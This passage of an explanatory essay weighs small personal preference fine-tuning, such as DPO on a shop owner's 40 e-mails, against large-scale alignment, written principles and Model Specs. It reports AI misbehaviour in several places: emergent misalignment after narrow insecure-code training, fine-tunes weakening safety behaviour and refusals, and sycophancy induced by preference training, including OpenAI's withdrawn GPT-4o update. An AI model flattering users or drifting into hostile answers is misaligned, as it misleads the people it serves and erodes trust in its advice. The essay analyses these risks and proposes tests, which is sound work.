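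| Common sense (WinoGrande) | 76.4 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 70.5 |

Both models got much better at programming, but Llama lost 6 to 10 points on the other three tests, while Qwen's score fell on only one of them. The same training can therefore harm one model much more than another. A broad dataset raised Llama's programming score to 67.2 with no comparable losses, so variety in the data seems to protect other abilities, and the owner's 40 e-mails have very little of it.

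Narrow training can also change a model's general conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave some hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The owner's polite e-mails are very different from insecure code, and there are only 40 examples, but the result is still a reason to test an adapted model on more than e-mails. Small fine-tunes can also weaken a model's existing safety behaviour, even when the training examples are harmless.

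### One person's taste and other people's values

The owner is the only authority on how the shop's e-mails should sound, so the owner's choices aren't wrong just because someone else would have preferred the longer replies. But one person's taste can't settle questions that affect other people. Forty consistent judgments from a landlord would show what the landlord wants, but not whether a model should help the landlord read a tenant's messages.

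Adding more people shows how much they disagree but doesn't settle whose view should count. In the Arabic dataset, preferred behaviour on alcohol ranges from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. The preferred responses for Egypt and Syria advise couples against holding hands in public, while those for Lebanon and urban Tunisia accept it. A model trained on the average of these answers would give bad advice nearly everywhere. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* avoids this by including the country in each question. However, only two or three annotators per country checked the test data, and people within a country also disagree.

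Large-scale alignment doesn't solve this problem either. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback on highly subjective values efficiently, effectively and without bias. Shaikh and colleagues argue that models trained to reflect many people match no one in particular. Data from a large group of raters do at least show some of the disagreements between people, which one person's data can't.

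Personal adaptation can also reward flattery. The owner judges answers to their own questions, whereas a hired rater usually judges answers to someone else's and gains nothing when an answer praises the person who asked. Suppose the owner asks the model for advice and prefers an answer that supports their plan to one that criticises it 70% of the time. With beta at 0.1, DPO's ideal solution multiplies the odds of the supportive answer over the critical one by about 4,800. Early stopping would prevent most of that increase, but the model would still shift towards supportive answers.

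Flattery has also been a problem in large-scale training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. It later named a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. OpenAI could compare that model with others and reverse the update, but the owner of a personally adapted model may enjoy the praise and never notice the problem. As precautions, the owner can leave requests for advice out of the training pairs and test whether the model still points out known flaws in plans.

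### Written principles

A written principle can cover cases that none of the comparisons include. "Never leave out a safety warning to keep a reply short" applies to damaged brakes, cracked forks and faults that the owner has never seen. Teaching the same rule through comparisons would take enough pairs to show that it holds in all these cases, and the model might still learn something narrower, such as "mention brakes".

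OpenAI's Model Spec describes publicly how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that more capable models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. People outside the company can read these values and object to them, which they can't do with 150,000 preference labels because a label records a choice without the reason for it.

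Principles also have gaps. "Care" and "human agency" may conflict when a customer insists on riding a bicycle with a damaged frame, and the words alone don't determine how blunt the reply should be. Comparing two actual replies settles this, at least for that case. Publishing a principle also doesn't make a model follow it, and OpenAI is exploring training methods that teach models why the principles matter.

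Comparisons and principles can also work together. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares responses according to written principles and can produce any number of labels. Shaikh and colleagues object that such general principles may miss fine-grained preferences. This criticism is fair for style, and OpenAI seems to have moved in a similar direction, since the new Model Spec drops much of its detailed style guidance. The shop owner can reasonably write down what must never happen and use the 40 comparisons to show how the e-mails should sound.

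### Building on an aligned model

Defenders of rapid adaptation can reply that it was never meant to replace large-scale alignment. The owner starts from a model that already answers requests, refuses dangerous ones and writes clearly, and wants to change only its style. Shaikh and colleagues provide some evidence that this starting point matters. They gave a base model the same examples as DITTO, which started from an instruction-tuned model. Whether the base model received the examples in its prompt or through SFT, it won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO. They suspect that a handful of examples can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

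Large-scale training also leaves out personal taste, sometimes deliberately. Liu and colleagues discarded every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a particular length. That makes sense for a general assistant, but the owner has good reason to teach a length preference. The filter would remove many of the owner's most useful pairs, including the one in which "Yes, it's ready. We're open until six" beat a much longer reply.

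The reply works only if adaptation leaves the earlier training intact, and the lost coding ability shows that it may not. The owner should therefore use the adapter only for customer e-mails and keep the original model for everything else. Before using the adapted model, the owner should give both versions a few dozen requests unrelated to the 40 e-mails, including some that the model should refuse, and compare the answers.

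Under those conditions, a small budget suits goals such as tone, length and format, and choices such as whether to greet the customer by name and whether to put the price first. In each case the model already produces both versions, and the owner can see within a few e-mails whether training has worked.

Rapid adaptation is a poor way to teach a model new skills, because comparisons between the model's own drafts mostly change how often it does what it can already do. It is also a poor way to make refusals dependable, even when the comparisons are about refusing. The chat models in Razin and colleagues' experiments refused fewer unsafe requests after DPO on pairs meant to make them refuse more.

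A few dozen judgments can't guarantee how the model behaves in rare cases either. If the owner checks 40 replies about damaged bicycles and finds a warning in all of them, the model could still omit it 7% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that it omits the warning less than once in 1,000 replies would take about 3,000 checks with no failures. If the warning must appear every time, the owner would do better to read those replies before sending them or have ordinary software add it.
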